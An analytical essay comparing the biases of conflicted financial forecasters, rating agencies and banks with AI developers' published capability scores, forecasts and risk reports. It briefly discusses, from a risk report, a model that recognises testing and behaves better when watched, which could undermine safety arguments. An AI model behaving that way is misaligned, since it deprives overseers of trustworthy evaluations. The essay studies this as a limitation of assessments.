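# What the record of conflicted financial forecasters says about AI developers' claims about their own systems

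## Analysts, rating agencies and AI developers as sources of claims

Someone who gives a forecast or a judgment has a conflict of interest when they gain more from one answer than from another. Finance has two well-documented cases. Banks employ analysts to forecast the profits of companies whose business the banks want, and rating agencies grade the debt of the borrowers who pay them. Researchers have compared decades of these forecasts and grades with the profits and defaults that followed, which is rarely possible for expert opinion. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish comparable judgments about their own products, including how likely those products are to cause a catastrophe. Investors and governments act on these judgments, often without the means to check them. The financial record is evidence on how far to trust them, provided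 the two situations are alike in the respects that matter.

### Analysts who work for banks

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and follows a group of companies, usually in one industry. For each company, the analyst publishes earnings forecasts, a recommendation to buy, hold or sell the shares, and often a price target, the share price the analyst expects in a year or so. The coverage of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was typical after it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Chittum (2026) reports in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* that within a week the brokers Needham, Canaccord Genuity and Wedbush had all rated the stock a buy, with price targets of $150, $135 and $120, when the shares stood at $81.92.

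Research of this kind earns a bank little directly. The larger fees come from investment banking, which includes advising on mergers and underwriting share issues. An underwriter buys newly issued shares from a company at a discount and resells them to investors. A company's managers choose their underwriters, and they have little reason to choose a bank whose analyst has told the public to sell the company's shares. An analyst who knows which clients the bank wants to win and where the bonus money comes from does not need to be ordered to write favorable research.

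An affiliated analyst is one whose employer does, or wants, other business with the company in question. For example, Goldman Sachs is listed as an underwriter on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it also forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will grow 161%, from about $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. Chittum notes that Needham's model has 156%, so Goldman's figure is not unusual, and it may turn out too low. A conflict of interest does not make any particular forecast wrong. Bias is the average gap between what a forecaster states and what turns out to be true, so it only becomes visible over many forecasts.

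### Rating agencies and the change of payer

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads, and three competitors followed by 1924. A rating is a letter grade, from AAA downward, that expresses a judgment about whether a borrower will repay. Each step on the scale, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. The Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* describes how the firms originally sold their ratings to bond investors in thick manuals. Their customers were therefore the people who would lose money if a rating was too generous.

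Regulators then made ratings matter to people who had never bought a manual. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, barred banks from holding bonds that the manuals graded as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, began using ratings from a few agencies it recognized by name to set how much capital brokers had to hold. A borrower without a good rating from one of those agencies lost access to many potential buyers for its bonds.

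Between those two dates, the rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging the borrowers whose debt they rated, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, date the switch to the early 1970s and attribute it partly to the high-speed photocopier, which let investors read ratings they had not bought. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, dates its start to the late 1960s and adds that subscriptions no longer covered the cost of analyzing larger and more complicated markets.

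Charging borrowers for ratings also had a benefit. Bush points out that under the old arrangement ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk, because everybody worked from the same public information. Borrowers who paid for a rating also gave the agency private information, which could make the rating more useful, but the same arrangement gave the agency a reason to please those borrowers. Bush puts issuers' share of the industry's revenue at 90%.

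The fee structure makes the problem worse. Jeon and Lovo quote congressional testimony by the law professor John Coffee that a borrower pays once for a consultation, in which the agency explains its model and indicates the likely rating, and again if it wants the agency to issue the rating. A borrower who dislikes the likely rating can stop after the first payment, and investors never learn of it. Approaching several agencies and publishing only the most favorable rating is called rating shopping. The fees are small relative to the debt, typically $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond, but an agency that loses a borrower also loses the fee on its next bond.

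### What AI developers state about their own systems

Developers make three kinds of claim about their models: claims of measured capability, dated forecasts, and the conclusions of risk reports.

A claim of measured capability reports how a model performed, usually as a benchmark score, which is the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model got right. Developers collect these scores in a system card, a long document released with the model that also describes its safety tests. Some claims are looser and include no number. For example, Anthropic tells investors in its stock-market filing that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and have become better at getting around some safety techniques (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, but an outsider would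 need Anthropic's permission to count the code.

Dated forecasts concern what AI will be able to do by a certain time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that the company's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is partly a plan, since OpenAI is working to achieve it, but people can score it once the date arrives. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. People can't score that estimate in the same way, because it has no date and nobody would be alive to check it if it came true.

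A risk report is a developer's published argument about how likely its models are to cause severe harm. Much of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In a 2026 report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its misalignment risk rating for high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

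Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behavior across the board, and which the company has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic assigns each argument a weaker grade, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, as long as they do not share a flaw. A model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves better then, might undermine more than one of them. The report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

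### Who plays which part

A sell-side analyst is a poor comparison for an AI developer, because the analyst works outside the company and also covers its competitors. An AI developer sells the product, forecasts its progress and assesses its danger. It also sets the thresholds used in that assessment. The August report opens with changes to two of Anthropic's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its own policy requires further safeguards or disclosures. One concerns the automation of AI research, and the other concerns biological and chemical weapons.

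Company managers and banks that estimate the risk of their own loans resemble AI developers more closely. Managers who publish forecasts of their company's earnings know more than any outsider, usually receive part of their pay in shares, and make decisions that affect whether the forecast comes true. Altman is in a similar position with respect to 2028. International banking rules allow large banks, with a supervisor's approval, to use their own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default when they calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital and lend more. Similarly, a developer that judges its model to be below a capability threshold avoids the safeguards that the threshold would have triggered.

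The AI counterpart of the rating agency is the outside reviewer, a body other than the developer that tests a model or examines a risk report. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, is one such reviewer. A reviewer always needs access from the developer and may also need money. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. The terms still resemble the two-part rating fee, because the party being judged learns the result before deciding whether the public will see it.

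| Role | What it produces | Who pays, or controls access | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-side analyst | Earnings forecasts, recommendations | The bank, partly from fees paid by companies | Investors |
| Rating agency | Credit grades | Investors until about 1970, borrowers since | Bond buyers, regulators |
| Manager forecasting own earnings | Earnings guidance | The company, partly in shares | Investors, analysts |
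| Bank rating its own loans | Estimates of default and loss | The bank, which needs less capital if estimates are low | Bank supervisors |
| AI developer | Test results, forecasts, risk reports | The developer | Customers, investors, governments |
| Outside reviewer of AI | Tests, critiques of risk reports | Funding varies; the developer grants access | Governments, the public, the developer |

### The money that rests on these claims

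Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company must submit to the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Two weeks later it proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that trading opened on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. By November 24 the price had fallen almost $30 from the open. The opening price and that valuation imply roughly 18 billion shares, so a statement about a model that moves the price by one dollar changes the total value of the shares by about $18 billion.

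Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to an amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can pay for them only if it grows very fast, and that growth depends on customers and lenders believing that its models will keep improving.

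Anthropic's structure includes some checks on financial incentives that a bank or rating agency lacks. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic explains on the filing's cover that a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements are too new at a listed company to have a track record.

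The filing also shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its words. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident. US securities law makes a company liable for leaving important risks out of a registration statement, so the warning protects Anthropic even though it looks like a claim against interest. Such claims normally deserve extra trust because they would hurt the speaker if believed. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks they play the danger down quite a lot. Both can be right, because the language is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with the odds that Amodei has given in public.

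### When a lesson from finance carries over

A lesson from finance applies to AI only if the condition that produced it in finance also holds for AI. The roles can be similar without that condition holding, so each lesson has to be checked separately.

Rating agencies once earned most of their income from investors. They moved to the issuer-pays model, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings, because investors could read ratings without paying and because borrowers had the best information. A published assessment of an AI model is just as easy to copy, and the developer holds the internal data. We should therefore expect reviewers of AI to drift toward dependence on the companies they review, whatever either side intends.

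Other lessons look much less certain. Researchers could measure analysts' bias because they could compare forecasts with the earnings that companies report every quarter. Outsiders can check a benchmark score in a similar way by rerunning the test. They can't do this for a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "low", because a year without a catastrophe fits "low" about as well as it fits "moderate". The financial record also supports believing developers in some cases. Managers and banks sometimes knew more than their critics and were right, so a developer's claim deserves belief when the developer has the same kind of private knowledge and a reason to report it accurately.

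## How a conflict of interest shifts a number, and in which direction

Suppose an analyst believes that a company's earnings will grow 10% next year. Each percentage point of optimism in the published forecast is worth $20,000 to the analyst, through a bonus that depends on the bank's relations with the company. Errors are costly too, because clients remember them, and a large error costs more than proportionally. Economists describe this kind of problem with four letters. The analyst believes x and reports r, gains B for each unit of optimism, and faces a penalty for error whose steepness is c. The best report is the value of r that makes this expression as large as possible:

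B(r − x) − (c/2)(r − x)²

A small exaggeration costs almost nothing, so some optimism always pays. The analyst should stop where the next bit of optimism adds as much to the penalty as to the gain. That happens when B = c(r − x), which gives

r = x + B/c

With B at $20,000 and c at $10,000, the analyst forecasts 12%. The two extra points bring in $40,000 and cost $20,000. A third point would raise the gain to $60,000 but the penalty to $45,000, so the analyst would end up with less. (In practice the penalty depends on how earnings turn out and not on x, but that only adds a cost the analyst can't influence.)

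The bias, B/c, does not depend on x. Strong and weak companies get the same two extra points, so readers can still trust the ranking even if every forecast is too high. The bias shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero while B is positive, and if B is negative the report is too low. An analyst can produce the same bias without knowingly lying, by repeatedly choosing the more pleasing of two defensible assumptions.

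Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), in *Reporting Bias*, applied a model of this type to company managers. They showed that investors learn less from a report when they don't know how badly the manager wants a high share price, because they can't separate the bias from good news. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that a sender who loses something by misrepresenting the truth almost always claims to be better than he would if the other side already knew it. He also found that senders of different quality make the same claims at the top of the scale.

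### Judgment laid over a model

Before 2008, a very large number of securities received top credit ratings, largely because of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts divided into parts, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. The senior tranche takes losses last, so it can earn an AAA rating even if the debts in the pool are mediocre. A rating agency's model simulates defaults and finds a level of loss that the pool should almost never exceed. If that level is 30%, the remaining 70% of the CDO can be rated AAA.

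Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained model outputs and final ratings from one of the three major rating agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the agency's model supported an AAA rating for 63.4% of a CDO, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. Of the agency's departures from its model, 84% were upward.

The agency departed furthest from its model on the CDOs with the weakest model results. In the weakest fifth, the model supported rating 42.6% of the deal AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the strongest fifth, where the model already supported about 85%, the agency added essentially nothing. CDOs with very different contents therefore came to market with AAA tranches of similar size. The banks that assembled the deals had free access to the agency's software, so they often knew what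 the model would produce before they asked for a rating.

Judgment can legitimately improve on a model. The agencies said their committees also considered the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, which the model left out. Griffin and Tang found that these features explained almost none of the variation in the additions. Later performance is a more direct test. If the committees had seen real strengths, CDOs with large additions should have performed better, but the agency downgraded them more. The paper's estimates imply that ten extra points of AAA raised the odds of a worse downgrade by roughly 20% to 40%, depending on which other factors the calculation included.

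Griffin and Tang also found that the model itself held AAA tranches to a looser standard than the agency published. The agency had published a maximum default probability for each rating. Until the end of March 2007, only about 1% of its AAA tranches met the AAA standard, and more than nine in ten met only the AA standard. Around April 1, new deals began to meet the published standard, though Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of a change. The agency kept applying the looser standard to older deals. It was stricter than its published standard for tranches rated BBB or lower, but those made up only about 5% of the rated value. Griffin and Tang estimated that without the additions, and under the published standards, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB.

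Griffin and Tang could not rule out that the agency had a good reason that their data missed. They also had no comparable agency paid by investors, so the study shows an upward bias that hurt accuracy but does not prove that fees caused it. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence of the agency compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought that statement seemed correct, since the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million, so a large bias can evidently develop without leaving much written evidence.

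An AI developer's risk report also combines test results with judgment. Outsiders could repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison if developers published the conclusion their tests alone would support alongside their final one. They would learn much more from finding that 84% of adjustments went in the same direction than from finding a single generous adjustment.

### Choosing among honest results

A published number can be biased even when everyone who produced it was honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modeled an issuer who sees ratings from several agencies, all of which make honest errors, and publishes the highest. Investors who take that rating at face value then overpay. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so an issuer gains more by shopping around for ratings on them.

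The effect grows with the number of results to choose from and with how widely they scatter, though most of the gain from extra results comes from the first few. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 50 about 2.25.

Evidence that shopping inflated CDO ratings is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz, as summarized by Ichimura (2009), found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches rated by only one agency, and downgraded them more severely. Shopping would produce this pattern, since a lone rating may be the only one the issuer liked. In Griffin and Tang's broader sample of CDOs, the pattern disappeared once they controlled for the year each deal was issued.

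A well-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could look at all the scores, release one model and leave the others unpublished.

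How much this helped is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures can't both be right, because more variants should give a larger gain. Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the arithmetic above if luck moves a score by about 5 points in either direction.

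Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't show that the copies differ. But a developer free to publish either score would publish 1069. The margins were about 20 points each way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. At that stage of voting, picking the best of 27 identical copies would add about 20 points on average.

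A second pair of entries, two different variants of a larger model, scored 1059 and 1097. Choosing the higher-scoring variant may have selected a better model as well as a luckier score. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. It adds that the advantage from luck fades as users cast new votes on the released model. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

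Arena seems right that luck gives no lasting advantage on its own site, but a variant that pleases Arena's voters is not necessarily better for other purposes. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also complained that Arena's reply did not address the withdrawn scores, which would have shown how well developers were doing. Both sides had something at stake, since many of Singh's colleagues worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product.

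Most benchmark scores lack Arena's safeguard, because the developer publishes the score once, in a system card, and no new votes arrive to correct for luck. Readers who don't know how many versions of the model the developer tried, or how many ways of running the test, can't tell how much of the score comes from selection.

### Banks that grade their own loans

In 2007, Germany began letting large banks use their own estimates of loan risk to set their capital requirements. Supervisors had to approve each risk model first, so the banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's own estimates determined how much capital it needed for some of its loans but not for others.

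*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to compare two large banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. One bank had already moved its loan to the new system, where the estimate set the bank's capital requirement, while the other was still waiting for approval. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank using the new system. For a typical loan, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

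The low estimates were also inaccurate. In an earlier draft, Behn and colleagues calculated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they held. Estimates that did not affect capital showed no such downward bias in the same years, so the recession after 2008 can't explain the underprediction.

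The banks apparently knew that their models understated risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans that the models rated as safer. Market power could also explain the higher rates, but banks that were short of capital, and had more to gain, understated risk by more.

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have lowered estimates they had already made. The shortfall was larger for loans that the banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made their models less accurate.

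*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar bias in the United States by another method. Large loans there often come from several banks, and each reports its own default estimate for the borrower. Plosser and Santos compared fifteen banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median for each loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

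The low estimates came disproportionately from banks with little capital. Regulators measure a bank's strength by its Tier 1 ratio, which is its core equity divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. When that ratio was one percentage point lower, estimated default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans where the median estimate was 0.7%. The relationship also held within individual banks over time, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect some banks being more relaxed about risk than others. It was even stronger among lead banks, which arrange the loan and have less freedom to stay out of it. That makes it less likely that banks with little capital gave low estimates because they joined only the loans they felt optimistic about. Incompetence would not explain why the errors were in a direction convenient for the banks.

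One of the supporting arguments is weaker than it looks, because researchers have used the same capital incentive to explain opposite results, and neither result supports it much. Under the rules, a small cut in the estimated default probability saves more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues therefore expected the most understatement on safe loans, and found it. Plosser and Santos expected the most on risky loans, because a bank needs a bigger cut there to save the same amount, and they found that too.

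Much of the variation in banks' estimates of default probability is ordinary disagreement. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found wide differences among nine large US banks, but only a few set default probabilities that were systematically high or low. A single low figure is therefore poor evidence of a motive.

### Which way an AI developer leans

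In each of these cases, people knew the direction of the financial incentive before they saw the data. Issuers want high ratings, and banks want low estimates of default. AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their numbers, and sometimes both reasons apply to the same number.

Claims about capability should lean upward, because customers choose the stronger model and a developer's share price depends on how good investors expect its future models to be. Meta's 27 variants are the best-documented result of that pressure. But customers start using a model as soon as it comes out and soon notice if it disappoints, so for current products c may be large as well. Forecasts for 2028 carry no such immediate penalty.

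A developer's conflict of interest should bias its measurements of danger downward, because crossing a capability threshold means extra safeguards. The developer doesn't have to falsify a test to stay below the threshold, since the result depends on how much effort goes into the test. If a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker can keep trying, so the best of many attempts is often the right measure of danger. The developer therefore benefits from making fewer attempts, whereas on the leaderboard more attempts produced a more flattering number.

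Developers also write their own thresholds, so they can revise those as well as their estimates. Anthropic revised its thresholds in its August 2026 risk report. The German banks did not have this option, because regulators wrote the formula that turned a bank's estimate into a capital requirement. Revising a threshold may be justified, because early thresholds were guesses about systems that did not exist yet.

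Anthropic could reasonably reply that it raised its misalignment risk rating in the same month, with no obvious commercial reason to do so. This is evidence that its reports respond to events, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. In the formula, r rises one for one with x however large the bias is, so a forecaster who always understates the risk by the same amount will still report more risk when the risk rises.

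Developers can also benefit from warning that their systems are dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and critics called this a way of advertising the model's power. OpenAI released the full version nine months later. In 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that powerful models should require a government license. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that year that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. The motive Ng described is plausible, because a license would be a smaller burden for a large company than for a small one.

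Developers' later behavior fits that theory less well. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, whose main duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared most small competitors. Many of the scientists who warn of catastrophe also have no model to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. The warnings may be both sincere and commercially useful, in which case we can infer little from the motive about whether they are true.

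A developer may exaggerate the dangers of future AI and understate those of the models it sells now. General talk about what AI may do one day triggers no safeguards and can make the company look both powerful and responsible, but a finding that a current model can help someone build a weapon triggers safeguards at once. Amodei's odds of catastrophe cover the whole future of the technology, while his company's "low" rating for misalignment risk covers particular models, so the two don't contradict each other. But the company's interests could easily push them in different directions.

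Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate some numbers. A high score for finding flaws in software attracts customers who want to secure their systems, but it is also evidence that the model could help attackers. If each extra point is worth U in sales and costs D in extra safeguards, the bias is (U − D)/c. Outsiders know neither U nor D, so they can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. Both can change from month to month, for example when a company is about to sell shares. Someone who assumed that developers always exaggerate, or always play down danger, would correct some of these numbers in the wrong direction.

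### Estimates just under a threshold

The direction is much clearer close to a threshold. The formula assumed that every unit of optimism was worth the same, but a threshold concentrates the whole reward at one point. Suppose that a developer must pay G, the cost of extra safeguards and delay, if it reports a danger estimate at or above T. If it honestly believes in a lower figure, it has no reason to shade it. If it believes x, somewhat above T, it can report a figure just under T and pay only the penalty for that error. Shading pays whenever

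(c/2)(x − T)² < G, or equivalently x − T < √(2G/c)

Suppose T is 100, G is 200 and c is 4. Every developer with an honest estimate between 100 and 110 then reports a number just below 100, and all others report their honest estimates. If honest estimates were spread evenly, the band from 98 to 100 would contain five shaded reports for every honest one.

Company accounts show a similar pile-up. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss managed to report a profit instead. Durtschi and Easton later argued that much of the pattern came from how researchers had scaled the figures and selected the companies, so the true share may be lower.

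Burgstahler and Dichev could see the pile-up because thousands of companies report earnings every year. AI developers have published only a handful of estimates that can be compared with a threshold, including Anthropic's estimate that AI has sped up the company's own progress by just under a factor of two. With so few numbers, nobody can tell a pile-up from coincidence, and some honest estimates will fall just below a threshold. Outsiders can still check whether the developer chose its method before it saw the result, and whether another defensible method would have put the estimate on the other side of the threshold.

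## When reputation keeps a forecaster honest

Rating agencies have long argued that borrowers can't buy good ratings from them, because an agency that inflated its ratings would ruin its own business. Investors would stop believing the ratings, and borrowers would then have no reason to pay for them. The same argument applies to anyone who sells judgments repeatedly. Economists analyze it as a repeated game, in which people can punish someone later for what they do now.

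### What a good name is worth

Suppose an agency earns π a year from honest work and values each year's income at δ times the income of the year before. (δ is below 1 because later money is worth less, and because the agency may not be around to collect it.) Everything it expects to earn from next year on is then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

Inflating a rating brings a one-time gain of g. With probability p, investors find out and the agency loses all of that later income. Cheating therefore pays when

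g > pδπ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the agency's future is worth 9π. When investors catch half of all inflated ratings, the deterrent is 4.5π, or four and a half years' income, which is far more than any ordinary fee. When they catch one in a hundred, the deterrent is 0.09π, or about a month's income. The agency values its reputation equally in both cases. Only p, the chance of being caught, differs, and it depends largely on how soon the truth comes out.

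Impatience weakens the deterrent too. With p at 0.5, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts it from 4.5π to 0.5π.

The formula also assumes that exposure costs the agency all its later income, which was never true of the large rating agencies. Hunt notes in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* that three firms accounted for 98% of the outstanding ratings from SEC-recognized agencies. Investors who lost faith in one of them had few alternatives, and many regulations required a rating even if investors didn't trust it. If a scandal costs an agency only a third of its later income, the deterrent is a third as large as the formula implies.

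More competition would make it easier for customers to leave, but it would also shrink π, the profit an honest agency stands to lose. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) reports that Becker and Milbourn measured competition by the market share of Fitch, the smallest of the three major rating agencies, and found that more competition led to ratings friendlier to issuers.

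A forecaster with imperfect information can mislead people and keep some credibility, because people can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque showed this in 1992, as Mariano recounts in *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (2008).

### How an agency can spend its reputation

After the mortgage crisis, the rating agencies said that deliberate laxity would have put their reputations at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defense with a formal model and found that it holds only when a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

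Suppose, for example, that inflating its ratings of complex products would double an agency's income from them for one year, and that exposure would destroy its whole business, including its ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.05, the deterrent is 0.45π. An agency that earns 20% of its income from complex products would gain 0.2π by cheating, so it stays honest, but one that earns 60% would gain 0.6π, so it cheats. The ordinary business increases what the agency can lose by cheating but not what it can gain. By 2006 Moody's earned more than 40% of its revenue from structured products, the category that includes CDOs.

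Mathis and colleagues' other result is less intuitive. In this kind of model, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or is honest only while that pays, and its reputation is the probability they assign to its being committed. Once complex products are a major source of income, an agency that is willing to cheat inflates its ratings with some probability at every level of reputation, and with certainty when its reputation is good enough.

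The rating agency with the best reputation has the most to lose by inflating a grade, but it also has the most to gain. Investors who trust an agency completely will pay full price for a security with an inflated AAA, and one more honest rating would hardly raise their opinion of the agency. If investors doubt the agency, its AAA adds little to what they will pay, so inflating a grade earns it little, and a run of honest ratings could still improve its reputation. If this is right, a spotless record is weaker evidence about the next rating than it seems.

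Mathis and colleagues' evidence comes from securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. The share of these securities that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. Their model predicts such a rise as the business grows. But the share would also have risen if the agencies had honestly believed that house prices would keep going up, or if issuers had become better at shopping for ratings. Mathis and colleagues describe the evidence as "some empirical support". They proposed a "platform-pays" system, which would break the direct commercial link between the issuer and the agency.

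### Products without a track record

Hunt thinks reputation fails for a simpler reason. An agency that has never rated a kind of product has no reputation for rating it, so it has none to lose by rating it badly. Bad ratings might damage the agency's reputation for rating other products, but it will accept that damage if the new market is big enough. Even if it knows that it can't yet rate the new product well, it will start at once unless it expects to earn more by waiting until it can.

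Investors can reasonably rely on agencies' ratings of new products while knowing that some are poor, as long as the ratings are good enough on average. Hunt argues that more competition and transparency would not solve the problem, because neither creates a track record where none exists. Subprime mortgage securities were a new product of this kind, since they had become an important market only in the 2000s. Hunt would make agencies hand back their profits on new-product ratings that turn out to be low quality, unless they had disclosed this at the start.

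In Cole and Cooley's model (*Rating Agencies*, 2014), reputation is strong enough to keep ratings sound even though the issuer pays, and the remaining distortion comes from rating shopping. They blame regulation more than the fee arrangement. When the rules let a bank hold less capital against AAA securities, the bank wants the AAA rating whether or not it is accurate, and it has no reason to abandon a lax agency.

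I don't think these accounts are fully opposed, because they describe different customers and products. Corporate bonds have existed for a century, some default every year, and many buyers want to know which ones will. Reputation has a good chance of keeping raters honest in that market. Buyers of a new CDO had no record to consult, and some mainly wanted the rating itself. For AI, the question is whether a developer's claims are more like ratings of corporate bonds or ratings of new CDOs.

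### Whose reputation is at stake

Fang and Yasuda compared the personal reputations of sell-side analysts with the reputations of their banks in *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research* (2009). They measured personal reputation by whether the magazine *Institutional Investor* had named the analyst to its annual All-America team, which is chosen by a poll of professional investors. They found that personal reputation restrained the bias that comes from conflicts of interest, while the bank's reputation alone did not.

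A plausible explanation is that analysts take their names with them when they change jobs, while damage to the bank's name is shared among thousands of colleagues. But the award may not have caused the restraint, since investors may have voted for analysts who were already independent. AI developers issue their risk reports in the company's name, and in this study the bank's reputation did little to restrain analysts. By contrast, three named people wrote METR's review of Anthropic's report.

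A forecaster who worries about reputation may also want to hide mistakes. Mariano's 2012 paper quotes an SEC report about an agency that had rated almost a dozen securities with a faulty model. Members of the committee responsible for those ratings knew of the error and considered the agency's reputational interest in not making it public. They left the ratings in place for several months, until the securities were downgraded for other reasons.

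Mariano's models show that reputation can distort ratings even if nobody pays for a particular answer. In these models, some agencies have precise private information, others have noisy information, and all want to look precise. An agency with noisy information may just repeat what everyone already believes. If it has no competitors, it may also give a bad rating to be safe. In the 2008 version, investors refuse to fund a badly rated project, so nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. If a competitor is waiting, the agency leans toward good ratings instead.

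### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their income from the models they assess, which is the worst case in Mathis and colleagues' analysis. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, but other income keeps a company honest only if a scandal would put that income at risk. Advertisers had little reason to care how many variants of Llama 4 Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena.

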